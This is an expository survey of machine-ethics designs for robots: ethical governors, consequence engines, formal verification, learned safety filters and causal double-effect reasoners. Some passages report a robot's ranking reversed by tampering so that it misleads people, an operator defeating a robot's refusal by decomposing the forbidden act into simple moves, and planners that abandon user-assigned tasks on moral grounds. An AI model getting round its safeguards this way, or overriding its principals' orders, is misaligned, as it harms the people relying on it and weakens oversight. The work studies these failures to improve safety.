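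Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. An article from SGR (Scientists for Global Responsibility) noted that a programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but that no precise definition of a civilian exists. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that even people find it very hard to tell civilians from fighters in wars where fighters wear no uniform, and stresses that somebody or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule applies.

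The governor's algorithm has a branch for surrender. If the robot recognises that a target has surrendered, it treats the person as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner. A robot that misses the signal never reaches this branch, and Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, expected robots to have trouble recognising surrender, partly because the signals depend on context. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, went further and called the idea of an ethical governor misleading and dangerous.

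Arkin conceded that much of this was true for now. In 2012, he and his colleagues wrote that accurate recognition of targets was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass people eventually, because robots can carry more kinds of sensors, process data faster and receive information from many vantage points at once. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* adds that a robot has no right of self-defence, and infers that it can take risks a frightened soldier would not. In another article, Arkin suggested using this freedom to find out whether somebody is hostile before any shooting starts. He described such systems as a medium- to long-term research goal and wanted humans to be able to override them.

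Arkin also told Weng that such robots should operate only in very narrow circumstances, in high-intensity wars between states and not in counterinsurgency. Sparrow agrees in *Robots and respect* that narrow limits may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others. This seems to be the strongest part of Arkin's reply, because it is the only part that does not depend on future sensors. But it excludes many of the wars in which civilians are hardest to recognise, so the governor offers no protection there.

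Another disagreement is over how well the robot must perform. Arkin compares robots with actual soldiers, who sometimes break the laws of war, and Schieman summarises his requirement as improvement on that record rather than perfection. Sparrow objects that this standard relies on a controversial moral theory that judges actions by their consequences. Applying Arkin's standard would also require error rates for robots and soldiers in comparable situations, and the simulated missions provided neither.

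Some newer governors use different inputs. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a robot-arm governor that predicts risk from the intention behind a task instead of sensing hazards in the scene. This makes the check faster and easier to interpret, but a task with a harmless intention can still injure someone whose hand is in the way.

### A governor for conversations

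In 2015, Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* adapted the design for meetings between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. People with Parkinson's can lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers may misread the resulting blank expression, which damages the relationship. The proposed robot sits in on the meetings and steps in when the interaction goes wrong.

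The military governor examines what its own robot is about to do. The new one monitors two people, and the robot does nothing unless a rule applies. A yes-or-no permission was no longer enough, because the robot had to choose something to say or do. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a set of responses. They wrote six, based on clinical manuals and research:

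- The patient yells.
- The patient uses foul language repeatedly.
- The patient interrupts the caregiver.
- The patient stays silent for too long.
- The patient leaves the seat before the session ends.
- The patient or the caregiver is at risk.

To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes. The rule applies if the voice later exceeds that average by a set margin for a set time. A sensor in the seat detects whether the patient has left. The seat must be empty for a set time, so that shifting position does not trigger the rule. When checking for interruptions, the robot ignores brief signs of attention such as "uh-huh".

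If several rules apply, the robot follows an order of priority, with safety first. It might turn its head to an angry patient and say "Let's calm down now." It also records which responses have failed so that it doesn't repeat them. But it has no effect rule to predict whether a remark will calm the patient or cause further embarrassment, so it can only find out by trying.

This robot has a milder version of the recognition problem. A microphone can measure silence, but that measurement doesn't show whether a patient has withdrawn from the conversation or is struggling to control the muscles needed for speech. The robot is also meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of its six rules concern the patient's behaviour, and a caregiver who shouts does not trigger the rule about yelling. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the system warned that the robot's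 responses should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised the responses.

In February 2017, Arkin told Weng that his group was testing the governor with people aged 50 or older but not yet with Parkinson's patients. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes interviews for an implementation presented that year, in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of a humanoid robot intervening and judged whether its responses were appropriate. Such interviews can show whether onlookers find a remark tactful, but not whether it helps a patient and caregiver during an argument.

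## A robot that simulates each action before choosing

Arkin's governor estimated the damage a weapon would do, but not where bystanders might move in the meantime. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that predicts both its own movements and those of others nearby. It uses a simulator, the kind of program engineers use to test a robot's software before running it on the real machine. Here the simulator keeps running while the robot works, as part of a component called a consequence engine.

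In a later talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) listed the three parts of the simulator: a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and anyone near it, and an exact copy of the robot's control program. For each action open to the robot, the engine runs a simulation forward from everyone's current position. An evaluator scores how dangerous each outcome is, and a separate layer of rules uses the scores to rank the actions. The engine runs alongside the control program, so the robot still works without the engine.

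### A person, a hole and four actions

Suppose that a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole, and only the robot has detected it. The robot can go ahead to the left, straight ahead, ahead to the right, or stand still. On the danger scale, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a probable fall into the hole. Winfield and colleagues gave these scores:

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
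|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls |

The rule layer then works roughly like this:

```
if the person's danger is the same under every action:
    pick an action that is safe for the robot
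otherwise:
    pick the action with the lowest danger to the person
```

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second branch applies, and the robot moves ahead and to the right, colliding with the person. A rule against ever touching a person would have forbidden the only action that prevents the fall.

The scores also count as "the same" when the person is equally doomed whatever the robot does. If the robot is too far away to help, all four scores for the person's danger are 10, and the robot looks after itself. In the second branch, however, the rule ignores the robot's own safety. If going right would destroy the robot and lower the person's danger only from 10 to 9, the robot would go right. In the 2025 talk, Winfield said the robot chooses the action with the lowest combined score. That gives the same answer for the table, where going right totals 8 and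 the others 10 or 20, but it would rule out going right in the example where doing so destroys the robot.

Winfield wrote on Robohub that the engine specifies only what the robot should not do. In the table, however, it rules out three of the four actions, so it effectively determines what the robot does.

### Three trials with small wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square of 60 by 60 cm in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A tracking system supplied A with the positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop connected to A over Wi-Fi. H drove straight ahead unless its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, and had no information about the hole.

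The engine restarted every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each interval it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have halved the number of actions. The 30 actions were movements to points on a grid around the hole and A's destination. A formula replaced the table's hand-made scores. It favoured points near the destination and, when the simulation predicted danger to another robot, points near that robot.

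In the first trial A was alone, and it always avoided the hole. In the second, H headed for the hole and A intercepted it in every run. A drove close enough to trigger H's own obstacle avoidance, which turned H away, and then continued to its destination. The paper does not give the number of runs for either trial. The rescue also depends on how the other party reacts to an obstacle. A person might step round the robot and keep walking towards the hole.

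The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reported that A rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

A had time to save one robot in each of those 14 runs. The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other and reaching neither, which Winfield called dithering. The engine keeps no record of its previous choice, so every half second it chose again between two nearly equal dangers. The successful rescues depended a good deal on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, and sometimes the engine detected one danger slightly before the other.

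Starting afresh also lets the engine correct its prediction of H's movement as A gets closer. The prediction assumes that H will keep going in a straight line at its present speed, which is never quite true. An engine with a memory would still need to correct for this.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair reason for not ranking two people, but a weaker one for letting the robot change course every half second. If the robot had chosen at random and kept to its choice, it would have favoured neither person and would probably have avoided many of the 14 failures. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov gave his fictional robots this solution in *The Robots of Dawn*.

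### What the model checker proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted to know what the engine would do in every case, not just in the trials that had been run. They rebuilt it as a small software agent and examined it with a model checker, which explores all possible executions of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in each.

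The new engine has a severity value for each outcome and gives humans priority over robots. It adds up the severities for humans under each action and keeps the actions with the lowest total. Of these, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The control program then chooses the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its destination. In the example of the hole, comparing the totals for humans leaves only the action that causes the collision.

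Adding up severities is meant to reduce the number of people harmed, but the result depends heavily on the scores. With the scores from the table, bumping into three people totals 12 and letting one person fall totals 10, so the engine would let the person fall.

Dennis and colleagues first tested the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans, who each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did confirm that neither human ended up in the hole if the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. A further calculation showed that the first human never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875.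 The robot's first move was always to a far corner, which put the hole in its way. Dennis and colleagues called the result an artefact of this set-up and did not expect both humans to be safe in general.

They then tested the engine without any world at all. It had to choose among four abstract actions. Each action could have any mixture of four predicted outcomes:

- a human falls into the hole;
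- the robot falls into the hole;
- a human is in a collision;
- the robot is in a collision.

Each of the four outcomes is either present or absent, so one action can have 16 sets of outcomes, and four actions can have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. The model checker explored them all. Dennis and colleagues proved that the engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. It selected an action it predicted would put the robot in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would put a human or the robot in the hole, or involve a human in a collision. They proved similar statements for the remaining outcomes.

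These statements establish only that the engine correctly applies its order of priority to the simulator's predictions. The proof remains valid even if the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine chooses to stand still, and the person falls. The proof also doesn't establish whether the priorities are right, since people supply them. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves it with only harmful options next.

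### Simulation compared with effect rules

In a simulation, standing still is one of the robot's actions, and the person keeps walking while the robot does it, whereas in a STRIPS-style model nothing changes unless the robot acts. The engine can therefore predict harm through inaction without a special rule, which neither Weld and Etzioni's planner nor Arkin's governor could do.

A simulation can also reveal consequences that nobody listed. In the e-puck experiment, no effect rule stated that a robot at a certain point would divert H from the hole. That result followed from the robots' positions and speeds and H's obstacle avoidance. The experiment is only partial evidence of this ability, though, because the scoring formula already favoured moving towards an endangered robot. Winfield and colleagues said that this part of the formula was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster.

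The designers still have to decide what the simulator represents and which outcomes the evaluator scores. The simulator can't show that a collision with the robot would break a person's hip unless it models such injuries. Even if it shows a person being deflected into the path of a bicycle, this won't affect the evaluation unless the evaluator has a score for that outcome. The simulation also looked only 10 seconds ahead, in which time H covered about 0.7 m, so H would have appeared safe at a distance of 0.8 m from the hole.

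The accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the robot models the other person. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, built a grid world with lava instead of a hole. Their robot judged the danger from the direction the human was facing and the distance to the lava. In one test, the human's route ran close to the lava without touching it, and the robot tried to block them although they were in no danger. The robot could also miss real danger, because a human on a zigzag path could reach the lava without ever facing it. When two humans were in equal danger, the robot saved whichever one the program had evaluated last, which was an accident of programming.

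Effect rules still have one clear advantage over simulation in that they identify what would make an action harmful. Weld and Etzioni's planner received the exact condition under which deleting a file would do harm, and could add a step to remove that condition. A simulation predicts what will happen but doesn't show which part to change, so the robot has to simulate other actions and see whether one turns out better.

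### Simulators learned from recordings

Winfield's simulator contained only what people had programmed into it. Several recent projects instead train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings of a robot at work. The network uses the current camera images and an intended action to predict what will happen next.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used one for harms that are hard to write down, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People label images as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns the difference. The check then looks beyond the next action. It gives each state *s* a value:

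```
V(s) = min( l(s), max over actions a of V(state after a) )
```

Here `l(s)` is negative if the failure has happened. Suppose the sweets are still in the bag, so `l(s)` is 0.5, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. Then `V(s)` is −0.2, so the spill has not happened but the robot can no longer prevent it. The filter takes over before the robot reaches such a state. This addresses the one-action limit of Dennis and colleagues' engine. The filter cut safety violations by 63.6 per cent compared with the unfiltered control program. Nakamura and colleagues added that the assurance covers only the robot's "representation of the world".

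That representation can be badly wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model of a simulated car on images that never showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model had to predict the car entering that area, it produced images of the car jumping out to a safe place. They therefore train several predictors and treat an action as unsafe when the predictions differ too much. This reverses the closed-world assumption, because the filter treats what it cannot predict as dangerous. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious as the errors grow.

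Neither remedy helps if the model discards the relevant detail when it compresses the images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe situation may then look identical, so the filter has to treat them alike.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct successor to the consequence engine, a system for robot arms. Before each short series of movements, a world model generates images of the result, and a small network scores the risk. If the score is too high, the arm retreats and the control program proposes different movements. In 60 runs on a real arm with staged hazards, the check reduced hazardous outcomes from 43 to 6. There were 13 hazardous outcomes without the predicted images, and 19 with a conventional collision check based on depth measurements. The system raised 3 false alarms in 60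 runs without obstacles.

Their simulated tests come close to a direct comparison between prediction and hand-written rules. A geometric collision check with exact information about the scene reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11 in 400 trials. It reduced drops and slips only from 56 to 49, because a slip is not a collision. The learned check reduced drops and slips to 25, and lowered the overall share of hazardous trials from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent on tasks it was trained on. On unfamiliar tasks the improvement was smaller, from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent.

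This check looks only about one second ahead, compared with about ten for the e-puck, whose world was far simpler. People still decided what counts as a hazard. Shan and colleagues defined four types and trained the network on about 25,000 labelled examples. *HexaShell* (2026) offers a simpler dry run, in which a language model that controls a robot can check how close a movement would come to an object before the robot makes it.

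### Reversing the ranking

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the engine into an "ethical layer", which generates possible actions, predicts their outcomes and evaluates them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that it is easy to turn this design against the person it is meant to help.

Their experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a humanoid robot played the part of the human. A second robot, the assistant, had information about which button was correct. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. About once a second, it worked out which button the "human" was approaching and predicted where both robots would end up under each of the five actions. It assumed the "human" would follow its pointing.

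The evaluation used a score between 0 and 1:

```
q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))
```

Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant calculated one score for the human and another for itself, and a single line of code determined how it used them:

- The ethical robot maximised the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong button, it waved and pointed to the correct one. Otherwise it did nothing.
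- The competitive robot maximised its own score. It went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing, and sometimes blocked the way.
- The aggressive robot maximised the human's score with a minus sign in front. When the human headed for the correct button, doing nothing was worth about −1 and pointing to the wrong button about −0.08, so it pointed to the wrong one.

The prediction was the same in all three cases. Rerunning a proof like that of Dennis and colleagues on the altered program would reveal the altered line, but the proof doesn't protect a robot that someone tampers with after delivery.

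Vanderelst and Winfield considered three ways this might happen. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or an attacker could break in. Fixed settings would prevent the second. Against attackers, they suggested encryption, or having the robot check its rules with a secure server and switch off the ethical layer if the check fails, but they did not expect these measures to stop a determined attacker. They concluded that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into robots whose errors can kill, such as driverless cars. In 2025 Winfield said that no ethical robots existed in the real world and that he expected none for some years.

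Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that an attacker who controls a car's software can cause a crash without any ethical layer, but they argued that a car without that layer takes much more work to turn into a weapon. Their argument is stronger for harms that require knowledge of the victim. To mislead the player, the assistant needs to predict where the player is going and how the player will respond to a gesture, and the ethical layer supplies both predictions. A checker that can only block actions is less useful to an attacker. Reversing its test would let harmful actions through, but the control program would still have to generate them.

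A newer design limits what a corrupted ranking can do. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a learned world model ranks the possible actions, while fixed rules about the robot's shape, speed and stopping distance decide which actions are allowed. In 600 simulated episodes, the combination's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the fixed rules alone. It was also 3 points higher than that of ranking alone, but this difference was too small to rule out chance. Someone who reversed the ranking could not make the robot take an action that the fixed rules forbid. But those rules would not stop the robot from pointing to the wrong button in the shell game, because doing so would not violate any of them.

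## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Winfield's robot ranked its actions by the danger it predicted for each. Moral judgements often do not follow such a ranking. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment from philosophy, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet many people judge them very differently. An action checker that receives only the number of deaths cannot distinguish between them.

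The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, offers one way to distinguish the two trolley cases. It permits an action with a good purpose to cause harm as a side effect, but not as a means to that purpose. The person on the side track plays no part in saving the five, whereas the man from the bridge saves them because his body stops the trolley. To apply the doctrine, a checker needs information about which consequences lead to which others.

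### A drone that can save people or a factory

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote out a military dilemma in enough detail for a program to judge it. A drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it gets there, a missile is on its way to a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher working. Or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile hit the shed. The encoding lists four facts before and after each decision:

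```
at the start:     humans_safe,   drone_intact,    goal_not_reached, factory_safe
block missile:    humans_safe,   drone_destroyed, goal_not_reached, factory_threatened
attack launcher:  humans_harmed, drone_intact,    goal_reached,     factory_safe
```

The designers also label each resulting fact as good or bad. After blocking, `humans_safe` is good and the other three are bad. After the attack, `humans_harmed` is bad and the other three are good.

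Under this version of the utilitarian principle, one decision is better than another only if both the good facts and the bad facts it results in are preferable to the other's. Without some way to compare civilians with a factory, the program cannot determine which decision is better. Bonnemains and colleagues therefore ranked everything concerning humans above everything concerning material goods, which makes blocking the missile the better decision on both counts.

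The deontological principle concerns only the act itself. The designers label each decision good, neutral or bad, and the program rejects the bad ones. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that both decisions were good in this context, so the program accepts both.

Their version of double effect has three conditions:

```
acceptable(d)  if  nature(d) is good or neutral
               and no bad fact of d leads to a good fact of d
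               and the bad facts of d are proportionate to its good facts
```

A bad fact is proportionate to a good one if it matters less or about as much. Blocking the missile passes this test but breaks the rule about means, because the encoding states that `drone_destroyed` leads to `humans_safe`. The attack does not break that rule, since harming the civilians does not help destroy the launcher.

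Whether the attack is proportionate depends on how good facts are matched with bad ones. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each bad fact needs only one good fact to justify it, the attack is proportionate because saving the factory justifies the harm. If every good fact has to justify some bad fact, the attack is unacceptable because saving the drone does not justify the harm.

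| Principle | Block the missile | Attack the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, humans ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the program compares sets of facts |

The doctrine forbids the drone from sacrificing itself for the civilians, and on one setting it allows the drone to abandon them. Bonnemains and colleagues were uneasy about this and asked whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

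Their program can also leave a machine with no acceptable choice. In the footbridge case, it rejects pushing the man because the act is bad and uses his death as a means. It also rejects doing nothing, because five deaths are out of proportion to one man's survival. A checker that blocks every unacceptable decision would need another rule to choose what to do in such cases.

The choice of principle also changes how a planner acts over a longer task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes planners that may depart from a user's orders for moral reasons. The purely utilitarian planner took more opportunities to rescue someone but sometimes gave up its assigned task to do so. The deontic planner broke no norms but did not attempt unplanned rescues.

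### Removing the harm to see if the goal survives

The drone's program needed an explicit statement that one fact leads to another. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) shows how to work this out from a causal model. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that applies several moral principles to the same description of a case. The description contains the available actions, their consequences, a number for how good or bad each one is, the agent's intentions, and an equation for each consequence.

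One of their examples is a care robot that wants Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The equations form a chain:

```
false_belief := lie
motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
healthy      := exercises
```

The false belief has a value of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore totals 4 and not lying totals −5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie.

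To test whether the false belief is a means, the reasoner keeps the lie but overrides the first equation, setting `false_belief` to false, and recalculates the rest. Mr Smith is then no longer motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The good result depended on the harm, so the harm was a means. More formally, *y* is a but-for cause of *z* if *y* and *z* both hold after the chosen action, and *z* no longer holds when the reasoner forces *y* to be false.

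For the trolley switch, the equations are shorter:

```
one_dies := throw_switch
five_die := not throw_switch
```

If the reasoner throws the switch but sets `one_dies` to false, the five still survive, so the one death is a side effect.

HERA's double-effect principle permits an action *a* only if all of these conditions hold, where *u* is the value of an act or consequence:

```
the act:         u(a) >= 0
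no bad aims:     u(c) >= 0 for every intended consequence c
a good aim:      u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c
no bad means:    no c with u(c) < 0 is a but-for cause of a c' with u(c') > 0
worth the harm:  the direct consequences of a have a total value above 0
```

Throwing the switch passes, but lying to Mr Smith fails the condition on means. The reasoner reads people's intentions from a list that the designers wrote, rather than working them out itself.

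The same test gives a different answer for the drone if the designers describe the collision in more detail. Suppose they add a fact, `missile_blocked`, and two equations under which blocking the missile both protects the civilians and destroys the drone. The reasoner can now set `drone_destroyed` to false while the missile stays blocked, as if the drone were armoured, and the civilians remain safe. The drone's destruction becomes a side effect, and the objection to self-sacrifice disappears. The problem that Bonnemains and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the encoding at least as much as from the doctrine.

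The but-for test can miss a cause when the harm would have happened anyway. In another of HERA's examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown four people unless the crew throws the biggest one overboard. HERA permits this under double effect because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. He would have drowned anyway. This may be tolerable on a sinking boat, but under the same test, a robot that gave a patient a fatal dose would not have caused the death if a second robot stood ready to give it instead. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, but they left them out because their examples did not need them.

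HERA's original models also represent facts about people but not the people themselves, so they cannot express whether the person harmed also benefits. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds the people affected and the agent's goals to the models. HERA can then check Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, under several readings of "means".

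### Judging a whole plan

A robot usually takes several actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer, because a step that makes matters worse may be necessary for a much better result later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extends the principles to sequences of actions.

The test for means is harder when an effect occurs more than once in a plan. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can find something in a dark room. If the reasoner removes the lamp's light, the candle still lights the room, and vice versa. Only removing both shows that the illumination was a means. But removing every occurrence does not always work. If a plan presses a light switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light as it was, while deleting one changes it. The reasoner therefore has to consider every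 subset of the occurrences, and the effect is a means if deleting some subset makes the goal fail.

In a plan with 20 occurrences of harmful effects, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. The number doubles with each further occurrence. Lindner and colleagues proved how hard the judgement is for each principle in the worst case:

| Principle | What would make the plan impermissible | Difficulty of checking |
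|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The plan contains a bad act | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of the actions would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Deleting some harmful effects would make the goal fail | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The plan uses harm as a means or fails one of four simpler conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Another reachable final state has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |
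| Asimov's First Law | Another plan would avoid a harm that this one leaves | PSPACE-complete |

To apply the deontological principle, the reasoner goes through the plan once and looks up the value of each act, so the work grows only in proportion to the plan's length. This is within polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

For a co-NP-complete problem, a single subset can prove a violation, and the reasoner can verify that subset quickly once it has been found. But to clear a plan, the reasoner must rule out every subset, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. Checking double effect is as hard as checking the ban on instrumental harm, because double effect includes that ban and its other conditions are easy to check.

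PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and probably harder. The utilitarian principle requires the reasoner to show that no reachable state is better than the plan's final state, so judging a plan can be as hard as finding one. Asimov's law requires a similar search for each harm. It also permits no option in either trolley case, because another choice would have avoided whichever deaths occur. The ordinary do-no-harm principle permits the bystander to do nothing, because the bystander's actions then do not cause the five deaths.

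Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` test requires little computation, partly because it doesn't check what purpose a harm serves and so doesn't have to evaluate the plan without that harm.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. This applies to a machine that must judge every possible case correctly. But if a household plan has five harmful effects, those effects have only 32 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly. The results matter most for long plans, where a designer may have to accept an approximate check or choose a principle that is easier to apply.

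### When the description decides the verdict

HERA's creators acknowledged that people have to build its causal models by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes this a central criticism, because the machine cannot change its causal model in a new situation. A deeper problem is that the person describing a case may determine the verdict by how they describe it, perhaps without noticing.

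Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work. They used a system based on HERA to model a smart home with a fire at night. The house could switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation:

```
lights_on   := turn_lights_on
can_see     := lights_on or daylight
leave_house := evacuation_attempt and can_see
people_safe := leave_house or not danger
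```

The designers gave `people_safe` a value of 10 and `lights_on` a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The house then did not evacuate anyone. Turning on the lights now counted as a harm, and it was also the means by which people could see their way out, so double effect ruled it out even though the benefit was ten times the harm.

The designers of that system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. If the reasoner removes the electricity use but leaves the lights on, people can still see, so the electricity use becomes a side effect. But this change may not be enough in the simplified model they published, which lists people leaving the house and the lights being on as the intended consequences but gives neither a positive value. Double effect also requires a good aim, so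 somebody would have to add the people's safety to the list of intentions or give their escape a positive value.

The footbridge case depends on a similar detail. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel used a single fact, `deadOnTrack`, for the man's position and his death. Without that fact, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means of saving them. If his position and his death were separate facts, the reasoner could remove the death and leave him on the track. The five would still survive, and his death would count as a side effect. The designers could still forbid the push by labelling the act itself as bad, as Lindner and colleagues did, but then the label alone would forbid it and the analysis of means would add nothing.

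An agent's reasons can also change the verdict. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, judge an action together with the conditions the agent takes to justify it. One of their tests is whether those conditions could still hold if everyone acted on them. An ambulance that uses its siren whenever this saves time fails the test if drivers would learn to ignore sirens once every ambulance did the same. A rule to use the siren only in emergencies might pass, although the ambulance would use its siren on an emergency trip under either rule. Kim and colleagues want designers to state the most general conditions they really accept as a justification. This makes it harder to choose a convenient description, but a checker cannot tell from the action alone whether the designers have been honest.

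Learning could take some of these choices away from designers. In the 2017 paper, a robot using HERA started out unsure whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither. After it saw somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits killing fell from 0.5 to 0.2. But the robot learned only the values, while the equations that link actions to consequences stayed fixed. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) also treats causal rules as certain, though it allows an agent to be uncertain about the facts of a situation.

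The best defence of HERA and similar programs is that every method of judging actions depends on a description, and the descriptions these programs use can be inspected. Bonnemains and colleagues list the subjective choices in their own model, including which facts to record, which of them are good, and how to compare sets of facts. They argue that formalising a case shows more precisely where such choices enter. A critic can point to the claim that destroying the drone saves the civilians and propose a different one. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a program that helps by identifying the encoded statement responsible for a verdict, such as the statement that lying is bad.

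This is an advantage, but the smart home example shows that inspection can fail. Each of its equations looks like common sense, and many readers would probably have approved them. Dennis and Fisher therefore don't accept that a system is correct just because the people affected have approved its explicit values. They also want designers to state what should happen in particular scenarios and check that the system does it.

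The smart home was required to always evacuate people in a fire, by day or night. For an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, harm to people ranked as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A model checker then checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

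Such checks can expose a bad value or a misplaced cause that nobody spotted in the equations. But they vary only the facts in the model, so a smart home whose model has no variable for smoke on the stairs could pass every test and still send people into the smoke.

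## A robot guarding soda-can towers: what inference overlooks

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Gordon Briggs, 2012) uses an example with hardly any ethics in it to isolate the effect of gaps in a machine's knowledge. A robot stands in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. Its knowledge base records who owns the cans of each colour, and its only constraint is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. A program can apply this constraint perfectly, so if the wrong tower falls, the fault must lie in the facts and predictions the program was given.

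The red tower belongs to somebody who is away, and the operator owns the others. When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. But the robot also obeys simple movement commands, such as "turn left" and "go straight". The operator steers it until it faces the red tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans. Its rules might look like this:

```
forbidden(A)  if  topples(A, T) and not owned_by_operator(T)
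topples(knock_down(T), T)
```

Here `A` is any action and `T` any tower. Nothing links `go_straight` to `topples`, so the engine derives no harm. The missing rule is easy to add:

```
topples(go_straight, T)  if  directly_ahead(T)
```

Briggs immediately found ways round it. The red tower may be hidden behind one that the operator owns, or a neighbouring tower may fall against it. If the robot can also move, throw and repaint towers, the programmer has to foresee far more. Repainting is especially awkward because the robot identifies owners by colour, so a red tower painted green could pass for the operator's. A malicious operator needs only one series of actions that topples the red tower without the robot predicting it.

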